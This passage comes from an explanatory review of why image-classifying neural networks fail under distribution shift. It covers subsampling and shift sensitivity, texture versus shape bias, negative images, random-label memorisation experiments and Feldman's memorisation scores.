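People can't see the difference between the two images in any of these pairs. The networks' most probable class nevertheless changed for a sizeable share of images:

| Network and software package | Crop | Small photograph on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6% | 18% |
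| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 7% | 19% |

Azulay and Weiss applied the same kind of shift to every image and didn't search for one that would fool the network, as an adversarial attack would. Near-ties between two classes don't explain the changed answers, since the probability of the top class moved by about 0.09 on average for ResNet-50 with the black background. An answer can change from wrong to right, so these figures measure instability, not lost accuracy.

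### How subsampling breaks shift invariance

Weight sharing ought to prevent a one-pixel shift from changing a convolutional network's prediction. If the picture moves by one pixel, every feature map does too, so the average over a whole map stays the same (ignoring the borders) and the classifier receives the same numbers. This holds for any picture, including one unlike anything in the training set.

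Shifting an image by one pixel can change a convolutional network's output because most networks subsample. To reduce computation, they repeatedly discard every second position of a feature map. Suppose a filter responds at exactly one position in a row of seven, giving 0 0 0 1 0 0 0. After the picture moves one pixel to the left, the row is 0 0 1 0 0 0 0. Both rows add up to 1. If the network keeps only positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the original row becomes 0 0 0 0 and the shifted row becomes 0 1 0 0. The sums are now 0 and 1, even though the object is equally visible in both pictures.

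A smoother response survives subsampling. If the same filter gives 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 before the shift and 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 after it, the four positions hold 0 4 4 0 and 1 6 1 0, and both sum to 8. The general condition comes from the sampling theorem of signal processing, which requires at least two samples per cycle of the highest frequency in the response. When a response $r$ meets this condition, its value at any position $x$ follows from the samples at the positions $x_i$ by interpolation with some fixed function $B$:

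$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i)$$

Adding this up over all positions gives

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x - x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i)$$

where $K$ is the same for every sample. The sum over the samples is therefore the sum over all positions divided by a constant, and the latter doesn't depend on where the object is.

Networks also apply nonlinear steps, which can make a smooth response sharp again. If the next step keeps only values above 5, then 0 4 4 0 becomes 0 0 0 0 while 1 6 1 0 becomes 0 6 0 0, and the sums differ again. Blurring the maps before subsampling, known as anti-aliasing, therefore solves only part of the problem.

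Sensitivity to small shifts increases with depth. In InceptionResNetV2, neighbouring positions in the last feature map correspond to points 60 pixels apart in the original image, so the architecture guarantees exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of such networks, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for later ones. They also trained a small network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. It was perfectly invariant to shifts, even on images of a size not used in training, and about as accurate (roughly 80%) as a similar network with subsampling.

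That comparison is good evidence that the network's architecture causes this particular failure, which can occur even when the network hasn't memorised any photographs.

### Why augmentation helps only with familiar pictures

A network could still learn to ignore shifts if its training images included enough of them. Data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images, should provide enough. The standard version takes a different random crop of a photograph each time it is used in training, so the same object appears in many positions.

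Azulay and Weiss suggest that training on shifted copies of images falls short because the loss covers shifts of the training images only, so a network can reach zero training error without learning to tolerate shifts of other images. ImageNet's photographs also tend to frame their subjects in similar ways. When Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in photographs of Tibetan terriers, they found that almost all were centred close-ups of the dog's face.

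They tested the idea by pasting photographs onto a background. When the photographs were close to the size that the network expected, a one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time. When the photographs were 100 pixels in size, the same change altered the answer of the more modern networks about 30% of the time. They also scored how typical each test image was by comparing its features in a ResNet-50 with those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. Sensitivity to a shift was close to zero for the most typical images and approached 30% for the least typical, even though all were crops of the kind used in training. On CIFAR-10, augmentation with small, shifted images made a network more stable mainly on images of that kind.

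The tolerance that these networks learn carries over to new photographs framed in the usual way, so it is a general rule with a narrow range and involves no memorised exceptions. The narrow range resembles the third step of the argument about memorisation, where a network learns nothing more general because almost no training loss is left to drive further learning. But a lack of variety in the training data explains the narrow range at least as well.

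### Texture against shape

Shifting an image preserves all its cues. To find out which cue a network relies on, researchers can alter an image so that two cues indicate different objects. Many researchers long assumed that networks recognise objects by shape, as people mostly do. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, reported that networks become sensitive to shape as they learn to classify natural photographs, and that such networks can account for people's judgements of shape.

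Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on images in which shape and texture conflict. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, in 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 images of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They kept only images that all four of the networks they tested classified correctly. They then combined pairs of images by style transfer, which keeps the contours of one image and replaces its surface patterns with those of another, to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, 80 per category. ResNet-50's top answer for a cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%.

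People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The measure, now known as shape bias, is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape or the texture}}$$

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
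| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match either the shape or the texture. In a later test of a ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shape and texture, 11.7% of answers matched the shape, 48.4% matched the texture, and 39.9% matched neither. This gives a shape bias of 19.5%. The other 80.5% is the proportion of shape-or-texture answers, not of all answers, that matched the texture.

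Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. They gave this result little weight, since a network trained on photographs may fail on drawings simply because drawings look so different overall. They used the conflict images to try to avoid this problem.

Networks use texture because it works on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 in which no feature could depend on more than 9 × 9 pixels, so it could not represent an object's overall shape. It still had the correct class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Elephant skin is also a real property of elephants, whereas the grass around a cow is only background. Texture therefore counts as a spurious feature only under shifts that change it, such as the toys and paintings in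 ImageNet-R. The ordinary ResNet-50 architecture can also use shape. When trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in random artistic styles, it had a shape bias of 81%.

### Negative images

Another way to separate shape from other cues is to invert the brightness of every pixel. If $X$ is a pixel's value between 0 and 1, its value in the negative image is $1 - X$. The contours stay where they were, and people usually recognise the object easily.

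Hosseini and colleagues, in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the same small network on three versions of the data. One contained only the original images. Another added their negatives with the same labels. A third added the negatives but labelled each one as the next class in the list, so that a negative of a car counted as a bird. All three networks classified 100% of their training images correctly, and on MNIST all three scored 99.5% on original test images. Their accuracy on negatives, scored against the true class, was very different:

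| Training images | CIFAR-10 originals | CIFAR-10 negatives | MNIST negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 79.7% | 38.7% | 28.3% |
| With negatives, same labels | 78.3% | 78.5% | 99.5% |
| With negatives, next class's label | 75.4% | 4.2% | 0% |

The mix of training images and labels determined how the networks behaved under this shift, not perfect training accuracy or high accuracy on ordinary test images. Perfect training accuracy alone can't explain the low scores of the network trained only on originals, because the network trained with correctly labelled negatives also fitted every training image.

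The group then tested whether a network could apply what it had learned about negatives to a new class. They trained on all the originals and on the negatives of nine classes, then tested on the negatives of the tenth. Accuracy was 97.7% on MNIST and 75.8% on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to a standard mean and spread within each small batch of training images. Without it, accuracy fell to 0% on MNIST and 15.6% on CIFAR-10. A plausible reason for the 0% is that the network had learned that negatives always belong to one of the other nine classes, as they did in training.

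Hosseini and colleagues also tried a penalty on large weights and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both are standard ways to discourage overfitting. They slowed and stabilised training but didn't change accuracy on the negatives of the missing class. If memorised details had prevented the network from using shape, these methods should have helped at least a little.

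### Images made by a rule

With photographs, nobody knows exactly how hard each cue is to learn. Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, avoided this problem by generating their images with cellular automata. A cellular automaton starts with a row of random cells and computes each new row from the one above by a fixed rule. Under rule 30, for example, a black cell with two white neighbours stays black, and a black cell with two black neighbours turns white. If 1 is black, 0 is white and the two ends of the row are joined, the row 1001110110 is followed by 1111000100.

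The network's task was to tell images made by a given rule from copies with their pixels shuffled. The copies contained the same number of cells of each colour, so only the relations between neighbouring cells revealed the answer. Lei and colleagues measured the difficulty of a rule by

$$S = (1 + k) \ln n_s$$

where $n_s$ is the number of colours and $k$ the number of neighbours that the rule takes into account. Rule 30 has two of each, so $S = 3 \ln 2 \approx 2.08$. Three common convolutional networks learned rules of this kind almost perfectly but began to fail when $S$ approached 10.

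To test for shortcuts, Lei and colleagues joined two images side by side, one made by an easier rule and one by a harder rule. Either part was enough to give the right answer. The networks' accuracy was close to what the easier rule alone would give, whichever side the easier part was on, and even when it filled only 20% of the image (about 45 of 224 columns). When the two rules were about equally hard, however, the networks did worse than they would have with the easier rule alone. The researchers conclude that shortcut learning is unavoidable in convolutional networks, and they suggest that the networks favour texture over shape because texture involves fewer pixels.

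That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. In every pair, the harder rule had an $S$ of at least 9.89, which is about where the networks began to fail even without a competing rule, so in most pairs they were unlikely to learn the harder rule anyway. The group also didn't test the networks on images that broke the easier rule, which could have shown whether they had learned anything from the other side. The experiment does clearly show that a small region of the image can be enough for near-perfect accuracy. Each image started from a new random row, so no test image repeated a training image, and high test accuracy had to come from a general rule rather than memorised images.

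### Data, training objective and architecture

These results don't explain why networks trained on photographs rely on texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) tried to separate three possible causes.

The cleanest test of whether networks find shape harder to learn than texture used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a different large letter. The large letter is the shape and the small letters are the texture, so the two cues differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 were at least as accurate when the labels referred to the large letter as when they referred to the small ones, and AlexNet learned the large letters faster and from fewer examples. Convolution therefore did not prevent these networks from learning shape.

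The training data had the largest effect. Standard random crops may contain as little as 8% of the photograph, which often leaves out most of an object's outline. A ResNet-50 trained on central crops instead had a shape bias of 28.4%, compared with 19.5% for random crops. The group then added further alterations one after another:

| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
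|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Shape bias more than tripled, but accuracy on sketches hardly changed after the first few steps, and ordinary accuracy fell by 5.5 points. A higher shape bias evidently doesn't guarantee a matching gain in accuracy under distribution shift.

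The training objective mattered less. ResNet-50 networks that learned without class labels, for example by predicting how far someone had rotated an image, had shape biases between 14.4% and 37.0%. The highest came from SimCLR, a method that uses strong colour distortion and blur. When Hermann and colleagues applied the same alterations in ordinary training with labels, shape bias was 40.4%, so SimCLR's score is probably due more to the alterations than to its objective. Architecture also had a modest effect. AlexNet was less biased towards texture than ResNet-50, but replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, which combines information from different positions according to their content, lowered shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%.

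An alteration's effect on shape bias seems to depend more on what it does to the cues than on whether it hinders memorisation. Random crops should make memorisation harder, as the added alterations should, because the details of a photograph look different each time. Yet the crops lowered shape bias, while the added alterations raised it. Hermann and colleagues didn't measure memorisation, however, so they can't rule out some contribution from it.

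### Shape in the inner layers

The same group also tested the strong version of the claim against the weak one, at least for texture and shape. They froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained a simple linear classifier on the values in an inner layer to name the shape in each cue-conflict image. With 16 categories, guessing would give 6.25%. At the last convolutional layer, the classifier named the shape correctly for 77.9% of images in AlexNet and 66.2% in ResNet-50, while the networks' own answers matched the shape for only 19.3% and 16.3%. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, since the classifier had trained on conflict images and the networks hadn't. Accuracy on shape fell in later layers, including the one where ResNet-50 averages each feature map and discards the positions.

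Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, looked inside the networks as well as at their outputs. They found that a network learns most of its information about shape in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and holds most of it in the last few layers.

For ImageNet networks, these results count against the strong version and fit the weak version well. It's less clear how far they extend to a network that learns one narrow distinction from scratch, because networks probably need some information about shape to tell ImageNet's many classes apart, even if they rely mostly on texture.

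### The case for architecture

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) argues that texture bias comes from the design of ordinary convolutional networks, not from their training data. In his account, small filters favour local patterns, and pooling discards the spatial relations that make up an overall shape. Augmentation would therefore change a network's behaviour but leave this mechanism in place, so the bias would return when the data shift.

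His evidence is a small experiment with 28 × 28 pixel images. In training, every square had a striped texture and every circle a dotted one, so either shape or texture was enough to tell them apart. When he then swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the networks classified by texture. The networks also did better on images with only texture than on images with only shape.

Kayyam's results are compatible with those from the Navon figures because the two experiments tested different things. Hermann and colleagues labelled their images by one cue at a time to test whether a network could learn it, whereas Kayyam made both cues available, which tests which one a network learns. His result is still weak evidence that convolution is the cause. He also tested a vision transformer, which uses attention, and a plain network without convolution, and the models consistently did better with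 texture alone than with shape alone. Perhaps stripes and dots were easier to learn than squares and circles of varying size. A variant of the convolutional network with sparser activity relied more on shape, which suggests that architecture has some influence, but the advantage disappeared on textured versions of two other datasets.

### Are these networks biased towards texture at all?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the texture bias that other studies had tried to explain. They make three criticisms of the cue-conflict test. Style transfer carries over colour and bits of contour along with the texture, so a network that gives the "texture" answer may be relying on those instead. It also covers the background with texture, so texture takes up much more of the image than the shape does. The human participants answered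 by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

Earlier work addresses the criticism about the background. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) laid the texture of one object over the silhouette of another and left the background unchanged. They concluded that networks have access to local relations between edges but not to the overall shapes of objects. Kayyam prefers this design because it leaves the background unchanged.

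Burgert and colleagues replaced conflict with suppression: they weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 squares and shuffled the squares. To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 images in 16 categories, and the people chose from written names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered images, for people and five of the networks:

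| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

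Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, while shuffling small squares reduced it by almost three quarters. The researchers conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape (the contours of parts). They also conclude that the architecture doesn't determine this, because a modern training procedure more than doubled the same network's score. CLIP, which learned from images with captions, came closest to people.

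The tests removed more shape than texture, however. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A larger drop in accuracy after shuffling therefore doesn't show that a network depends more on shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, and modern training often includes alterations that look similar, which may have prepared some networks for the test. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. Kayyam also objects that neither cue fully disappears.

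The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. The 3 × 3 shuffle leaves squares about 75 pixels wide and destroys the object's overall layout, yet the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy. That is consistent with Baker and colleagues, who found that networks use local edge relations but not global shape. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, rearranged animal silhouettes so that the local features survived but the configuration didn't, and also concluded that networks lack people's sensitivity to the whole. The two sides still disagree about whether the local cue is better described as texture or as small pieces of shape. For robustness, this matters less than whether the cue still works after the shift.

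The cues a network relies on also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images and found that networks for aerial and satellite pictures depended most on texture, while those for medical images depended more on colour. Neither result is surprising, since a field of wheat has no characteristic outline and the stain in a tissue slide carries information. A shift in staining between hospitals, as in Camelyon17, therefore changes a cue that is useful for the task.

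### Silhouettes and crosses

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) introduces 120,000 images of objects with substituted textures, seen from many viewpoints. It still describes networks as more biased towards texture than people are.

A broader comparison appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many architectures and training methods, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, others patches of texture such as fur without an outline, and others arrays of many small objects, which keep the inner details but lose the typical outline.

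No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette identified the object. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still easily named what was shown, but most of the networks failed. These networks labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail, as Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) also reports.

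Overall, models trained on both images and text had accuracies more like people's, which fits Burgert and colleagues' result for CLIP. But they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue. Neither news report gives accuracy figures, so it's hard to say how large the gap is for the best models. The variety of networks is still informative, because if convolution were the whole cause, one would expect at least some architectures without it to match people on silhouettes.

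### Shared cues and memorised examples

Texture, brightness and the easier of two cellular-automaton rules are cues that a whole class of training images shares. A network that labels a cat with elephant skin as an elephant has never seen that image, and is applying what it learned from many photographs of elephants. Most of those photographs would have memorisation scores near zero. A network can therefore learn a shortcut that fails under distribution shift without memorising any examples.

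Tests with conflicting cues can't show that memorisation is harmless. A network might classify most animals by their fur and memorise the few hairless cats in its training set. A new image with conflicting cues would contain none of the memorised details, so the network would classify it by texture. A second network that never learned to classify the hairless cats correctly would give the same answer. The two networks would have the same shape bias, even though only the first fits the argument about memorised exceptions.

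As with the pneumonia networks, only an experiment that varies memorisation itself could tell these cases apart, and none of the experiments above did this. Hosseini and colleagues came closest in their work on negative images, where two standard methods against overfitting made no difference, but they didn't check how much those methods reduced memorisation. If networks learn most of their information about shape in the first few epochs, as Islam and colleagues report, and fit unusual examples later, then memorisation happens too late to stop them from learning shape. It could still help explain why the final classifier gives shape so little weight.

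## Experiments that measure memorisation

Researchers have measured memorisation in two ways. In random-label training, they assign labels to images at random, so a network can fit them only by memorising. In the second method, they train on ordinary labels and estimate how much the network's prediction for each image depends on having trained on that image. Almost all of these experiments test networks on images from the training distribution, so any conclusion about distribution shift is an inference.

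### Random labels and random pixels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random class and trained standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. These are the results without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights:

| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
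|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers, no convolution | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and they began to fit them sooner than randomly labelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do.

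A short construction shows how few parameters a network needs for this. Take a network with two layers:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot x - b_j,\ 0)$$

We can choose $a$ so that the $n$ training images give $n$ different values of $a \cdot x$. We number the images in increasing order of this value and put $b_1$ below the first value, $b_2$ between the first and second, and so on. For the first image, only the first term is above zero, so $w_1$ alone sets the output. The output for the second image depends on $w_1$ and $w_2$, so we can set $w_2$ to give any output for it without changing the first. Each further weight fits one more image in the same way. If an image has $d$ pixel values, the network needs $2n + d$ parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is 2 × 50,000 + 3,072 = 103,072, compared with 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

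Networks reached low training error even on random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this rules out one explanation of good test accuracy, that training only ever reaches simple rules, because such training would have left a high error on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose gradually with the share of random labels. The networks evidently used the real pattern where there was one and memorised the rest, as in the argument about lost structure, though here no general rule could have fitted the randomly labelled examples.

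Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018), in *Déjà Vu*, measured how many images a network can remember if that is its only task. They picked $n$ images from a pool of $N$ = 15 million and trained small convolutional networks to tell the chosen images from the others. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ possible selections, so recording one takes $\log_2 \binom{N}{n}$ bits, or about 220,000 bits for 20,000 images. A network with 300,000 parameters identified about 20,000 images with 90% accuracy, so it stored a little under one bit per parameter. When they also mirrored the training images and shifted them by up to one pixel (18 versions of each), the number fell to 10,000. Augmentation therefore makes memorisation harder but doesn't prevent it, and a network can memorise details that survive small changes to the image.

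### Simple patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replied that networks treat real data and noise differently. They trained a plain network for one epoch 100 times, from different starting weights. On real data, it classified many images correctly in nearly every run and others wrongly in nearly every run. On noise, the images differed much less in difficulty, as one would expect if the network had to learn each one separately.

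Arpit and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of true and random labels. Accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. Over the same period, the networks' decision boundaries became more intricate, as measured by the share of new images whose predicted class could be changed by an alteration too small to see.

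The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) suggests why networks learn shared patterns before they memorise individual examples. Suppose that 100 images share a feature and that each changes the weight on that feature by one unit in training. The changes add up to 100 if all the images have the same label, but if the labels are random, some raise the weight and others lower it, so they mostly cancel and leave a total of around 10.

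This order of learning fits the first two steps of the argument, in which a network learns a shortcut and then memorises the exceptions. But the patterns that training reinforces across examples need not be core features. Almost all the cow pictures contain grass, so training reinforces grass just as it reinforces the cow's shape. Experiments with random labels can't show which of the two a network would favour, because no second rule would fit the exceptions.

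Arpit and colleagues found that dropout considerably slowed the fitting of random labels, with little loss of accuracy on real data. This makes dropout's earlier failure to help on negative images somewhat more informative about whether memorisation is to blame, although networks can still memorise with dropout.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) tested convolutional networks that trained first on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on new ones. The first stage helped with the second under some settings, but under others it hurt because the later layers had become too specialised. The inner layers of a network that has only memorised can therefore still carry reusable information about images, contrary to what the strong version of the claim would suggest.

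### Agreement on old images, disagreement on new ones

Most random-label studies report only that accuracy on new images is at chance. Attri and Guth, in *Memorization in image classification*, asked what memorising networks predict for new images. They trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, 20 with random labels and 20 with random pixels in place of the photographs. The networks in each group had the same training data and settings and differed only in their random starting weights. To measure disagreement among $M$ networks about an image, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

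$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $p_m$ is the set of class probabilities from network $m$, $\bar{p}$ is the average over all the networks, and $H$ is the entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. The divergence measures how much the networks disagree, separately from any uncertainty they share. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 100% and another gives "dog" 100%, each has zero entropy but their average doesn't, so the divergence is high. If both give cat and dog 50% each, the two terms cancel and the divergence is zero.

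Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either training or test images. Those trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they became more confident and disagreed more. Networks trained on random pixels disagreed about as much on test images as they would if their predicted classes were independent. These results count against the idea that memorising networks all work as the same lookup table, for instance by giving each new image the label of the most similar training image, because they would then agree on new images too.

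If memorised exceptions behave similarly in ordinary training, they should add errors that differ from one network to the next, whereas a shortcut should produce the same errors in every network. The networks that Recht and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 made many of the same errors, which looks more like the effect of a common shortcut or harder images than of memorised exceptions. This doesn't refute the argument about lost structure, in which the shortcut also causes the wrong answers after a shift.

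### How many repetitions memorising takes

If a network stored each image separately, the size of the training set shouldn't affect how often it needs to see an image before it has memorised it. Attri and Guth recorded the number of epochs until training accuracy reached 95%, using training sets of 3,125 to 50,000 images. One curve described the results well:

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

With a fixed batch size and learning rate, $a$ was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 for all three. Setting $b$ to 75,000 gives these numbers of epochs:

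| Training images | True labels | Random labels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 34 | 59 | 53 |
| 50,000 | 12 | 36 | 31 |

The decline is unsurprising for true labels, since learning one image helps the network learn the others, but it is odd for random labels, because one image's label contains no information about another's. Attri and Guth conclude that networks don't memorise images independently, but they don't identify the mechanism.

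Multiplying the formula by $n$ gives the total number of image presentations, $an + b$. The term $b$ looks like a fixed start-up phase of about 75,000 presentations, or roughly 700 weight updates, whatever the network is learning. A larger training set spreads this phase over more images. The researchers also raised the batch size and learning rate in proportion to the size of the training set. For random pixels, this removed the advantage of larger sets, so the start-up phase can't be the full explanation.

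Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend, that networks took more epochs to fit noise as the dataset grew. They used plain networks on MNIST and trained to 100% accuracy, and either difference might explain the disagreement. Attri and Guth ran each configuration only once and present their curve as a description of their data rather than a general law.

### Scoring single images

Random-label experiments show what networks can memorise. To find out what they do memorise in ordinary training, researchers use the memorisation score, and a related score for the effect of one training image on another image. The influence of training example $i$ on an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is

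$$\text{infl}(i, x) = \Pr[h(x) = y \mid i \text{ in training set}] - \Pr[h(x) = y \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

where $h$ is the trained network. The memorisation score is the influence of an image on itself, $\text{mem}(i) = \text{infl}(i, x_i)$. Suppose we train ten networks, seven of them with a certain photograph of a Highland cow and three without it:

| Image to classify | Correct, photograph included | Correct, photograph left out | Score |
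|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph itself | 7 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 (memorisation) |
| Another Highland cow, from the test set | 6 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 0.52 (influence) |
| A dairy cow, from the test set | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 0 (influence) |

Leaving out one image at a time would be far too expensive. With 50,000 images and a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the images, so that every run provided evidence about every image. With $t$ runs, and with $p$ = 0.3 as the share of images left out, the expected squared error of a score is at most

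$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, and 2,000 on ImageNet. The formula limits the typical error to about 0.035 for CIFAR-100 and 0.05 for ImageNet. Strictly, the scores describe training on 70% of the data, where rare kinds of image have even fewer examples.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though the highest-scoring ones included mislabelled and ambiguous pictures as well as unusual ones.

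Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image (a score of at least 0.25) had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class. They found 1,015 such pairs on CIFAR-100, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which each depended on a single training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and almost all of that drop came from the 888 images.

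In these pairs, the network learned something from a memorised photograph that carried over to a new one. This rules out the narrowest sense of memorisation, in which the network uses only accidental details of one picture, except where the two pictures share those details, as some do. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, but more than 80% of the influences were lower. A test set from another source would contain few such near-duplicates, so this part of the benefit would probably disappear.

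Most memorised images weren't in any pair. Of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images with memorisation scores above 0.25, at most 6% had a large measured influence on a test image. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, also notes that not every memorised example has a significant effect on a test example. The other memorised images may have had many small influences, or the network may have fitted them using details that helped with nothing else.

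### Why rare images may need memorising

Feldman had predicted such pairs from theory, and his argument is the main objection to treating memorisation as a fault. He assumes that each class is a mixture of a few common subtypes and many rare ones. Photographs of birds, for example, vary by species, viewpoint and surroundings.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training images are the only examples of their subtypes. Fifty belong to subtypes that each make up 0.1% of all images, and the other fifty are outliers of kinds that will hardly ever recur. Memorising the first fifty helps with about 5% of new images, while memorising the outliers helps with almost none but does no harm. Because there is only one example of each subtype, the training data doesn't show which images are outliers, so memorising all 100 gives the best results.

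Feldman's theorem puts a price on each single example that an algorithm $A$ fails to fit:

$$\text{err}(A) \ge \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{single examples that } A \text{ misclassifies}]$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here $\text{opt}$ is the lowest achievable error and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subtype. The chance that the subtype occurs exactly once among $n$ training images is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of subtypes that occurred once.

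In Feldman's example, there are 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 training images, and the frequency of the $k$-th most common subtype is proportional to $1/k$. About 17% of the training images are the only example of their subtype, and $\tau_1$, the expected frequency of a subtype that appears once in the training set, is about $0.47/n$. An algorithm that guessed among ten classes for these images would get nine tenths of them wrong, so its error would be about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47) above the optimum of about 15%.

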